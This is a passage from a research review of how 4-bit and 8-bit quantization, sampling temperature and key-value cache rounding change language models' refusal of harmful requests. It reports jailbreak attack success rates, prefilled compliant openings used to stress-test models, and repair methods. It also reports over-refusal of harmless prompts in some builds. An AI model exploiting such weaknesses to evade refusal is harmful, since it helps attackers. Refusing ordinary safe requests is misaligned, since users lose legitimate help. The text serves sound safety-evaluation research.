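Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reported more reassuring results. In seven of the eight text-only models they tested, standard 4-bit quantization was close to neutral for safety, and sampling temperature mattered more. They used a factorial design, varying precision and temperature together, so they could also detect harm from quantization that appears only at high temperatures.

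Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable word. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. At temperature 0, it always picks "Sorry". At temperature 1, it starts one reply in ten with "Sure", even though its weights haven't changed. If quantization shifted these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the model would still refuse every time at temperature 0, but would start twice as many replies with "Sure" at temperature 1.

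Chen and colleagues' figures for Llama-2 fit Prasad and Pal's conclusion. Attacks on the 16-bit model succeeded 0.3% of the time with default sampling and 29.8% of the time at temperature 0.95. At that temperature, 4-bit AWQ raised the success rate by another 7.3 points. For this model, the temperature setting is at least as much of a safety concern as AWQ.

The relative effects of quantization and sampling on safety vary across models and studies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a higher temperature made all of the Llama-based models more harmful but had no visible effect on the Mistral-based ones. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that quantization influenced safety more than sampling did. 8-bit models stayed about as safe, while 4-bit models tended to do worse. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the literature as mixed, with quantization sometimes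 weakening refusal and sometimes strengthening it.

Random sampling also makes small effects of quantization hard to measure. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested four instruction-tuned models, one of which also accepts images, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal under some combinations and compliance under others. A comparison that samples one reply per prompt could easily count such flips as effects of quantization. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) addresses this problem with matched perturbations.

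### Korean and Arabic prompts

Most of these audits used English prompts. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) also tested Korean and Arabic, using MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the share of safe replies from three text-only models and their 4-bit versions.

| Model | Build | English | Korean | Arabic |
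|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 16-bit | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemma-7B | GPTQ | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-7B | AWQ | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16-bit | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AWQ | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |

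The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-7B is the most worrying case. Its rate of safe replies fell by 7 points in Korean and 9 in Arabic but did not change in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem. Its SafetyBench accuracy dropped by only 2.3 points.

Llama's GPTQ build lost even more in Arabic, but its SafetyBench accuracy also fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so an accuracy check would have revealed the damage. The 8-bit methods that Al Hakim and colleagues call dynamic adjust the rounding while the model runs, and they mostly stayed within 3 points of the original.

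The drop in safe replies may overstate the rise in harmful ones, because the judge for MultiJail could also label a reply invalid, meaning unrelated or nonsensical, and the published figures include only the safe share. On the other tests, nonsense could count as harmful. When quantized with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, Gemma produced only invalid or irrelevant replies, yet its attack success rate was 100% on two English benchmarks.

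### Repairing a quantized build

The repair that Chen and colleagues propose, Q-resafe, trains the quantized build to prefer the original model's replies. Both models answer the same prompts. The method marks the original's reply as preferred (y₊) and the build's as dispreferred (y₋), then minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, π₀ and π are the build's probabilities before and during the repair, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength. This is direct preference optimization, a common training method. If β is 1 and the repair doubles the probability of a refusal and halves the probability of a harmful answer, the expression inside σ rises from 0 to 1.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

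Q-resafe updates only the weights that matter most for safety, which it identifies by multiplying each weight by its gradient. It then rounds the update to the quantized model's precision. In a 4-bit Llama-2 model, updating the top 60% of weights lowered the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 GPU-hours. Updating only the top 20% took half an hour but left the rate at 13.9%. On a QLoRA model, ordinary preference training reached the same 2.4% attack success rate as Q-resafe but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2, so choosing the weights mainly saves time.

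The repair needs the 16-bit original or another well-aligned model to supply the preferred replies. It doesn't check the quality of those replies, so if the original complies with a harmful request, the quantized model is trained to prefer that reply.

Al Hakim and colleagues avoid retraining by leaving the critical weights unrounded. They estimate each weight's importance from the squared gradient of the loss. A weight's safety score is its importance on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, minus its importance on ordinary instructions. They add a similar score for fairness and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits.

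By default, this method keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits. The average is then 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which cuts the memory saving from 75% to at most 30%. Keeping 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits and saves up to 60%. With that setting, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, was 6.7%, compared with 9.7% for the original model, but its SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

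With 60% protected, the same model's share of safe replies was far higher than the original's, at 66% versus 15% in Korean and 89% versus 32% in Arabic. Beyond preserving its original behavior, the method may be making the model more likely to refuse, because it rounds the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks and spares those tied to AdvBench. General answer quality held up on AlpacaEval, but none of the four safety benchmarks measures over-refusal, so the gain may come partly from refusing harmless requests.

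Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change what the quantization method optimizes. Ordinary methods try to reproduce the original's outputs. Theirs also pushes the build away from the base model, the version from before instruction and safety training:

L = KL(p_tuned ‖ p_build) − α KL(p_base ‖ p_build)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in distillation. The first term covers the tuned model's 500 most probable tokens, and the second covers the 500 tokens on which the tuned and base models differ most. If the tuned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 and the base model gives it 0.1, the loss is lower for builds that keep that probability high.

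Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, a harsh setting. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench at 16 bits, 57.5 with the best existing method and 60.1 with theirs. The gains were smaller on Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points). Optimizing Llama-2-7B took 26 minutes instead of 22, and perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41.

The abliterated Llama kept its full SafetyBench score, so these gains don't establish that the builds refuse more harmful requests. The calibration data consist of 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which would seldom elicit a refusal. Wee and colleagues also ran a jailbreak test on Qwen2-7B, where their method had the lowest attack success of those compared. This test is more relevant but covers only one model.

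Other researchers repair safety that a model lost in fine-tuning. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the quantization settings so that harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations. In a fine-tuned Llama-2, average harmfulness fell from 37.3% to 7.6% and task accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The experiments used 8-bit rounding by default, so the result doesn't show that the method can offset damage from 4-bit rounding. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes projecting the quantized weights back into a subspace associated with safe behavior.

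### From text-only to vision-language models

None of these audits or repairs involved a vision-language model, and Al Hakim and colleagues list multimodal models as future work. Rehman and Shafique, and separately Kurz and colleagues, quantized vision-language models, but they measured hallucination and confidence rather than refusal.

The text-only results apply most directly to a vision-language model that receives a typed request and has only its language model quantized, because the same kind of quantized weights process the request. But multimodal training has usually changed those weights, so a result for Qwen2.5-7B doesn't carry over to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The text-only audits show that quantization can weaken refusal and that the effect depends on the method and the model, but not how large the effect will be in a given vision-language model.

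The effect of quantization on refusal is less certain when the request is in an image, because it also depends on whether the image encoder is rounded. If the encoder stays at full precision, the language model receives the same visual tokens as the original, and any change in refusal comes from the rounded language weights. If the encoder is rounded too, the tokens themselves change, and text in the picture could fall into the partly legible range where Song and colleagues found that jailbreaks worked best.

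An audit could separate these effects by testing four versions of one model: the original, one with only the language model quantized, one with only the encoder quantized, and one with both quantized. Each version would get the same harmful requests as typed text and as text in an image, along with harmless requests and a reading test. If refusals dropped only for images and only when the encoder was quantized, that would point to the visual tokens, while a drop for typed requests would point to the language weights.

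The measured effect of quantization on refusal would depend strongly on the choice of attack. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Qwen-2-VL-72B refused 7% of role-play attacks with images, 22.5% of FigStep attacks and 96.5% of attacks with optimized pixels. Quantization could lower the role-play refusal rate by at most 7 percentage points, so a test that used only role-play attacks might find almost no effect even if refusal fell sharply on the other attacks.

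Some requests also have no text-only equivalent. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared questions about an image with requests to mark something in it, such as an object that could help someone cause harm. All five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused the marking requests less often. The judge counted a mark on a clearly irrelevant object as a refusal, so a quantized build that got worse at locating things could appear safer. The study therefore reports locating ability separately, and a test of quantized builds would need to do the same.

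## Controlled perturbations: is quantization the cause?

An audit that finds fewer refusals in a 4-bit build doesn't show what caused the drop. Rounding changes most weights slightly, but many other changes to the weights would have the same total size. If refusal is fragile in general, any change of that size might weaken it, and audits would disagree because they tested different models. But if refusal depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which varies by quantization method, two 4-bit builds of the same model could behave differently.

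Ege Kaya tested these explanations in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026), using the text-only chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Kaya compared each 4-bit build with its 16-bit original, then replaced the rounding error with artificial errors of the same size. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

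### Changed labels without a changed rate

Kaya first measured how often the judge's label changes when the model has barely changed. The models always picked the most probable token, and rerunning the same weights gave identical text. The 8-bit builds assign almost the same probabilities as the originals, yet 65% to 93% of their replies to harmful requests differed somewhere in the wording. The judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B.

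The overall rate of harmful replies hardly changed, with paired shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Many of these replies were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny difference could change an early token and switch the reply from one to the other.

This makes the 8-bit build a useful null comparison. At 4 bits, the changed-label rate was 18.0% for Qwen2.5-3B, 18.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 8.0% for Qwen3-4B. About half of these changes also occur at 8 bits, where the overall rate does not shift. Random sampling also changes labels. Two sampled runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% for a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build. Kaya therefore tests for a shift in the overall rate and reports changed labels only as context.

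The 8-bit build had no detectable effect on the rate, but it did change individual answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared quantization with other causes of changed answers, using two models that choose one option from a fixed list. On 2,400 text questions, restarting the server, switching software or changing the batch size altered at most 0.92% of decisions. Quantizing to 8 bits altered 0.88% to 2.12%, and quantizing to 4 bits altered 3.50% to 5.79%. Contrary to their prediction, one of the 8-bit formats was distinguishable from a restart.

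### Two shifts in opposite directions

The original models rarely comply with plain harmful requests. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 1.6% of them, which leaves few harmful replies to compare. Kaya therefore supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let each build continue from the same words. This brings more replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a weakening of refusal should be easier to measure.

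With this start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of 562 requests, compared with 18.0% for the original, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The label changed on 101 prompts, 68 toward harm and 33 away from it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the difference between these counts would have a standard deviation of about 10, so a difference of 35 is hard to attribute to chance.

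Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build wrote which reply. For Qwen2.5-3B, these labels give a much larger shift of 19.4 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The sample included every pair on which the judge's two labels differed, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge labeled neither reply harmful. The interval is wide because each of those 25 stands for about 16 prompts, so a single one can move the estimate by 2.8 points. Only about 4 of the 19.4 points come from the fully labeled group.

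The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. In the fully labeled group, only the 4-bit build gave a harmful reply in 34 pairs, and only the original did in 9. The judge tended to miss harm in replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as they began to comply, which probably explains part of the gap between the two estimates.

The other two models showed no significant shift with a supplied start. By the judge's labels, both stayed within 5 points of their originals.

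Kaya then gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts and let them write their own openings. This time, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original. The original fulfilled 45.0% of the requests and the 4-bit build fulfilled 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points with an interval of 6.2 to 14.0. The 8-bit build's rate was only 1.3 points lower than the original's, a difference that could be due to chance. When Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening on the same prompts, the 4-bit drop nearly vanished, so the drop depends on Llama writing its own opening.

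The 4-bit Llama is not clearly safer. It also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, although its refusals of plainly worded safe requests didn't change. If every unfulfilled jailbreak request counts as a refusal, the model's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests (d′) barely changes, from 1.44 to 1.42, while its threshold for refusing (c) falls from 0.59 to 0.32. The increase on harmless requests rests on only 22 changed labels, and Kaya did not plan that test in advance.

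Qwen3-4B had no significant shift on the jailbreak prompts either. Its 4-bit build had complied 10 points more often on an earlier set of 200 prompts, which alone would have suggested a substantial safety loss. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Shuffled, flipped and scaled errors

To find out whether the rounding pattern mattered, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the 4-bit weights. The difference, E, is the rounding error. Adding E to the 16-bit model reproduces the quantized model's behavior almost exactly. Changing E before adding it produces the controls.

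The table shows this for four weights of 0.12, −0.31, 0.46 and 0.70, rounded to multiples of 0.1. The real, flipped, shuffled and Gaussian errors all have the same size of 0.046, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

| Version | Errors | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | −0.02, +0.01, +0.04, 0 | 0.10, −0.30, 0.50, 0.70 |
| Sign flipped | +0.02, −0.01, −0.04, 0 | 0.14, −0.32, 0.42, 0.70 |
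| Shuffled | +0.04, 0, −0.02, +0.01 | 0.16, −0.31, 0.44, 0.71 |
| Gaussian (random) | +0.03, −0.02, −0.02, +0.02 | 0.15, −0.33, 0.44, 0.72 |
| Half size | −0.01, +0.005, +0.02, 0 | 0.11, −0.305, 0.48, 0.70 |

If any disturbance of this size pushed a model the same way, the shuffled and Gaussian versions would reproduce the model's shift. Kaya built three of each version for the two models that had shifted. The results are shifts in the rate of harmful or fulfilled replies, in percentage points.

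| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to the original | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Sign flipped | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random versions average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. Scaling the real error changes behavior almost in proportion, and flipping its sign reverses the estimated shift. Neither flipped build differs significantly from the original, but each differs clearly from the real 4-bit build. These results are strong evidence that the specific rounding error caused the shifts in both models.

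These results don't show that rounding disturbs refusal more than random noise does. For Llama-3.2-3B, three of the six random versions produced shifts with intervals that exclude zero, two downward and one upward. The shifts across the random versions have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is less than two standard deviations from their average, so the real rounding error could be a fairly ordinary draw from a wide distribution. The evidence that rounding has an unusual effect is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B, where none of the random versions had a clear effect.

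Llama-3.2-3B may also tend generally to comply less when perturbed. Its three shuffled versions shift by an average of −4.8 points, about half of the real shift. Kaya estimates that up to a third of the shift doesn't reverse when the sign of the error is flipped.

The half-size error matters for pre-deployment checks because a developer would probably ignore its effect on perplexity. It raised Llama's perplexity on the model's own harmless replies by about 0.5%, but lowered its compliance with jailbreak requests by 5.8 points. No real quantization method produces a build with this half-size error. Kaya also ran no task benchmark, so the result applies to perplexity checks, not accuracy checks.

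### Equal bits, different behavior

If the pattern of the error matters, methods that use the same number of bits should sometimes give different results. Kaya's default format rounds each weight to the nearest value on its grid, with one scale for every 64 weights. MXFP4 is another 4-bit format with a different grid. The bits per weight below include the stored scales.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
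|---|---|---|---|
| Default, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| Default, groups of 32 | 5.00 | +4.1 | – |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

AWQ changed the rate of harmful replies in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B. Q4_K_M changed the rate in neither model, although it changed the label on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen and 11.5% for Llama. Lost quality does not predict these changes in rate. On Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 raised perplexity more than any other working format but did not change the rate of harmful replies.

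One result is hard to explain by the error pattern alone. In Llama-3.2-3B, the errors from the MXFP4 and default formats point in nearly unrelated directions (median cosine similarity 0.07), yet both formats made the model much less compliant. Either the similarity across all the weights misses a shared component that affects refusal, or some of the effect is the model's general response to disturbance.

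Quantization methods look more alike on ordinary text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two methods in a pair mostly handled the same texts badly, with an average correlation of 0.82. Even so, one method can make a model more likely to refuse a borderline request while the other makes it less likely.

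### Internal signals predict little

The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified offers a possible mechanism. Kaya measured each model's activation along this direction just before the reply or, when the start of the reply was supplied, just after that start. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B's activation shifted away from refusal, as expected, and the flipped error shifted it slightly toward refusal. But MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian versions shifted it nearly as far away from refusal without making the model more harmful.

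Across 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between this internal movement and compliance was −0.44 (not significant). Across 14 builds of Llama-3.2-3B, it was −0.54 (just significant). The double-size error, which made Llama refuse most, moved its activation toward compliance. A developer therefore couldn't use this measurement instead of testing the model's replies.

*Silent Alarm* reports a similar gap between internal measures and behavior in other text-only models. It counts the words that a model's internal state favors before the model replies. In three Qwen3 models, 4-bit quantization made words associated with compliance relatively more prominent on dangerous prompts. The share of harmful replies didn't rise in any of the three, and in the smallest it fell from 20.4% to 18.8%.

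### Random noise in earlier studies

Kaya's matched design extends a comparison by Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, which measured ordinary language ability. They replaced 8-bit rounding errors in weights and activations with artificial errors of equal size. BLOOM models performed about as well with either kind of error, but LLaMA models performed much worse with the artificial errors. Errors concentrated on small values nearly destroyed performance, and errors proportional to each value did the least damage. So the size of an error doesn't determine its effect on ordinary tasks either.

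Results on refusal under random noise seem at first to conflict with Kaya's. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four text-only chat models in random directions. The models kept refusing plain harmful requests up to a certain distance, beyond which refusal collapsed abruptly, while ordinary ability declined gradually. Peng and colleagues call the stable region a "safety basin".

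The prompts probably explain the difference. A plain harmful request usually gets a firm refusal, so a small disturbance doesn't change the outcome. Jailbreak prompts lie closer to the boundary between refusing and complying, and Peng and colleagues found that slight changes to the weights could stop these prompts from working. Their jailbreak test on Llama-2 used only six prompts, but Kaya also found, in a much larger test, that compliance with jailbreaks is sensitive to small errors.

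Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compared quantization with random weight noise in Llama-3-8B, without matching the size of the two changes to the weights. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered average task accuracy from 67.8% to 65.3% and raised attack success from 10.7% to 21.0%. Noise that lowered accuracy to 64.9% raised attack success only to 14.7%. Two other ways of scoring the replies gave the same ordering. For a similar loss of accuracy, rounding damaged refusal more than noise, at least in this build. Kaya's random versions differed so much from one another that this comparison would need many noise samples to be conclusive.

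### How close the decision was

All of these results depend on how close a model's decision was before compression. The margin is the lead of the chosen option over the alternative. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied margins in text-only reward models, which score candidate replies so that software can pick the better one. If quantization adds random error with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the chance that the decision flips is

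P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half a standard deviation flips 31% of the time, a margin of one flips 16% of the time and a margin of three almost never flips.

Across 30 combinations of model and method, 89% to 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ. Flips in opposite directions often canceled out. One 4-bit build changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, making 60 worse and 59 better, so its accuracy barely changed. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same kind of cancellation in tests of social bias on 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

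Random error can reduce refusals overall even when it is equally likely to push a reply toward refusal or compliance. Suppose 100 refusals and 20 compliant replies are close to the boundary between the two, and noise flips a quarter of each. The model loses 25 refusals and gains 5, a net loss of 20. This could explain some of the refusal losses in audits. It doesn't explain Kaya's two main shifts, because shuffled and Gaussian errors didn't cause similar shifts on average.

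The formula also fits chat models less well than reward models. It overestimated the flip rate in all 30 reward-model tests but underestimated it for a chat model that Shewale and colleagues used as a judge, predicting 23.6% when the true rate was 37.6%. Blagojevich and Sunderland summarize results from Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, who propose that quantization systematically shrinks margins instead of only adding noise. The fitted shrinkage predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1 point.

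Larger models may be less fragile. In Shewale and colleagues' Qwen3-based reward models, the share of decisions with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. Audits of small chat models may therefore overstate the effect on large ones, although nobody has measured refusal margins across sizes in this way.

### Audits that disagree

Kaya's results give a simple reason why some audits find weaker refusal at 4 bits and others, like Prasad and Pal's, find little change. Each audit tests particular builds, and the rounding error differs between builds. Kadadekar's finding that Q4_K_M builds changed much less than AWQ and GPTQ builds is compatible with this explanation, as are the results for harmless requests in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026). In that paper, quantizing to 4 bits raised refusals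 of safe prompts by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered them by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while no 8-bit change was significant.

The result also depends on the choice of prompts. The same 4-bit Llama build looks unchanged when the start of its answer is supplied, but much less compliant on jailbreak prompts. An audit that used only one of these tests could accurately report either no change or a large drop in compliance, depending on the test.

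A developer can therefore learn little about a new build from its bit width or from another team's audit, and has to compare the build with the model it was made from. The comparison needn't take much computing. All of Kaya's logged runs, including the control builds, took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

These experiments offer a method for testing vision-language models, but they provide little evidence about how quantization affects those models, because all three of Kaya's models are small and text-only. The controls also disturb all the quantized weights together, so they can't show whether errors in an image encoder would matter more than errors in the language model. Even if the encoder stays at 16 bits, an image could change the effect of quantization. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank picture can move a model's refusal threshold, so a rounding error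 might change whether the model refuses a request with an image attached but not the same request in text alone, or the reverse.

The same controls would work on a vision-language model, where researchers could shuffle or flip the rounding error separately in the encoder and the language model. For visual token pruning, Wang and colleagues' random pruning is already a rough equivalent. It didn't raise attack success the way importance-based pruning did, so there too the size of the disturbance didn't predict its effect well.

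## Serving experiments: compressed attention memory and approximate attention

An operator can compress a model's key-value cache or approximate its attention without changing the weights. Two companies serving the same downloaded model can therefore get different behavior if one stores the cache at 16 bits and the other at 8. A safety test covers only the serving settings used in that test. Nearly all the safety evidence on these settings comes from text-only models.

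### Eleven text-only models with a rounded cache

Xu and colleagues rounded the cache of eleven chat models, with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, to between 2 and 8 bits while keeping the weights at 16 bits. The 1,894 prompts included 840 harmful requests from the public benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, 450 XSTest prompts that test whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar, and 541 IFEval prompts that test whether it follows formatting instructions. The WildGuard classifier labeled the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

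Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance:

refusals lost = (prompts refused at 16 bits but answered with the rounded cache) / (prompts refused at 16 bits)

By this measure, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals at 4 bits, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only about 3%, from 5.22 to 5.37. Xu and colleagues call this a silent collapse of safety. Qwen-2.5-7B failed at 6 bits, while Gemma-2-9B held up at 3 bits and failed at 2, so they conclude that no single precision is safe for every model.

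The measure ignores changes from compliance to refusal. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed many labels without shifting the overall rate, and similar random changes would produce "lost refusals" here too. Judging by the published rates, this is mostly what happened to Mistral. The original model refused 328 of the 520 prompts. With the 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those but refused 44 others that it had not refused before. The refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

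The table gives both measures for selected models on AdvBench.

| Model | Cache bits | Perplexity relative to 16 bits | Refusal rate | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 1.03× | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 1.10× | 72.7% → 72.7% | 10.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3 | 2.6× | 72.7% → 77.5% | 11.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 4 | 1.03× | 91.9% → 88.5% | 5.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 1.26× | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
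| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 4.8× | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | 9.1× | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 1.5× | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 335× | 99.0% → 8.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 1.06× | 99.0% → 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 6,900× | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4 | 1.10× | 98.8% → 99.0% | 0.2% |

When a model refuses almost everything, it has few compliant responses that could become refusals, so the two measures agree. They differ for Mistral and Mixtral, which originally complied with many of the requests. At 3 bits, Mixtral no longer refused 11.4% of the requests it had originally refused, but its overall refusal rate still rose.

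The net refusal rates give little evidence of silent collapse. Across all eleven models, whenever the AdvBench refusal rate fell by more than 5 points, perplexity rose by at least 25%, which an operator who measured perplexity would notice. The best candidate for a silent loss is Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits, which refused 18 fewer prompts with almost no change in perplexity. But on HarmBench, the same setting raised its refusal rate from 44.1% to 47.2%.

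Perplexity was still a poor guide to refusal, because it often rose while refusal of harmful requests held steady. Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits had nearly five times its original perplexity and refused slightly more harmful requests. It also refused 30.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 7.6%, so the extra refusals don't show it had become better at recognizing harm.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary ability deteriorated before refusal did. At 8 bits, the AdvBench refusal rate was unchanged, but the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction had dropped from 69.5% to 59.9%. At 6 bits, that share was 16.8% and perplexity was 1,803, or 277 times the original value. (Xu and colleagues report this as 1,803 times, apparently mistaking the value for the ratio.) This is the reverse of differential degradation, and almost any capability test would have detected the decline.

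The 4-bit results for Qwen are also hard to interpret. According to the labels, the model complied with about 90% of AdvBench's harmful requests but refused 97% of XSTest's safe prompts. Garbled output might explain these erratic labels, but the human annotators counted garbled text as refusal and still found that about 90% of the refusals in their sample were lost.

### Eight-bit formats in a real server

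The strongest evidence of a loss under realistic conditions comes from a much smaller test. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, can store the cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The e4m3 variant of FP8 uses four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction, while e5m2 uses five and two. Between 1 and 2, e4m3 values are 0.125 apart and e5m2 values are 0.25 apart, so a cached value of 1.1 becomes 1.125 in e4m3 and 1.0 in e5m2.

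Xu and colleagues served Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM on an ordinary graphics card and gave it 100 AdvBench prompts. The model refused 99 with a 16-bit cache, 93 with an e4m3 cache and 69 with an e5m2 cache. Of the 99 prompts it refused with the 16-bit cache, it no longer refused 7 (7.1%) with e4m3 and 30 (30.3%) with e5m2.

Random label changes can't explain the e5m2 result, because 30 prompts changed toward compliance and none toward refusal. The e4m3 result is weaker, with seven changes in one direction and one in the other. With evenly spaced 8-bit values, the same model lost only 0.2% of its refusals. The term "8-bit cache", like "4-bit model", therefore covers more than one setting.

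Qwen-2.5-7B was the most fragile of the eleven models, so these figures probably overstate the risk for most others. Xu and colleagues don't report perplexity or accuracy for the FP8 settings. This model followed instructions less well even with the gentler 8-bit rounding, so a capability test might have caught the problem here too.

Speed measurements would not have revealed the loss of refusals in another experiment, which used speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small Qwen model drafted tokens, and Qwen-2.5-7B accepted or rejected them. Reducing the larger model's cache from 16 bits to 3 lowered speed only slightly, from 25.3 to 24.2 tokens per second, and raised the share of drafts accepted from 38.8% to 43.4%, but refusals on a set of AdvBench prompts fell from 87.5% to zero.

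### Outlier channels and refusal

Xu and colleagues attribute the losses to the same outlier effect that makes weight rounding coarser. Suppose one channel of the cached keys ranges from −15 to 15, while a channel that matters for refusal ranges only from −0.8 to 0.8. If they share a 4-bit scale, the range of 30 divides into 15 steps of 2. Both 0.6 and −0.6 then round to 0, so the refusal channel carries no information. At 8 bits, the steps are 0.12 wide and 0.6 becomes 0.59. The refusal channel would also keep its information at 4 bits if it had its own scale, with steps of 0.11.

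The large channel is off by at most 1 in a range of 30, so the vector keeps most of its overall size. On this account, perplexity could stay low while refusal fails, because perplexity depends on the whole vector.

Giving each channel its own scale helps only if the refusal channels are small. The average squared rounding error is proportional to the square of the step, so the share of the error that separate scales remove is

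1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R²

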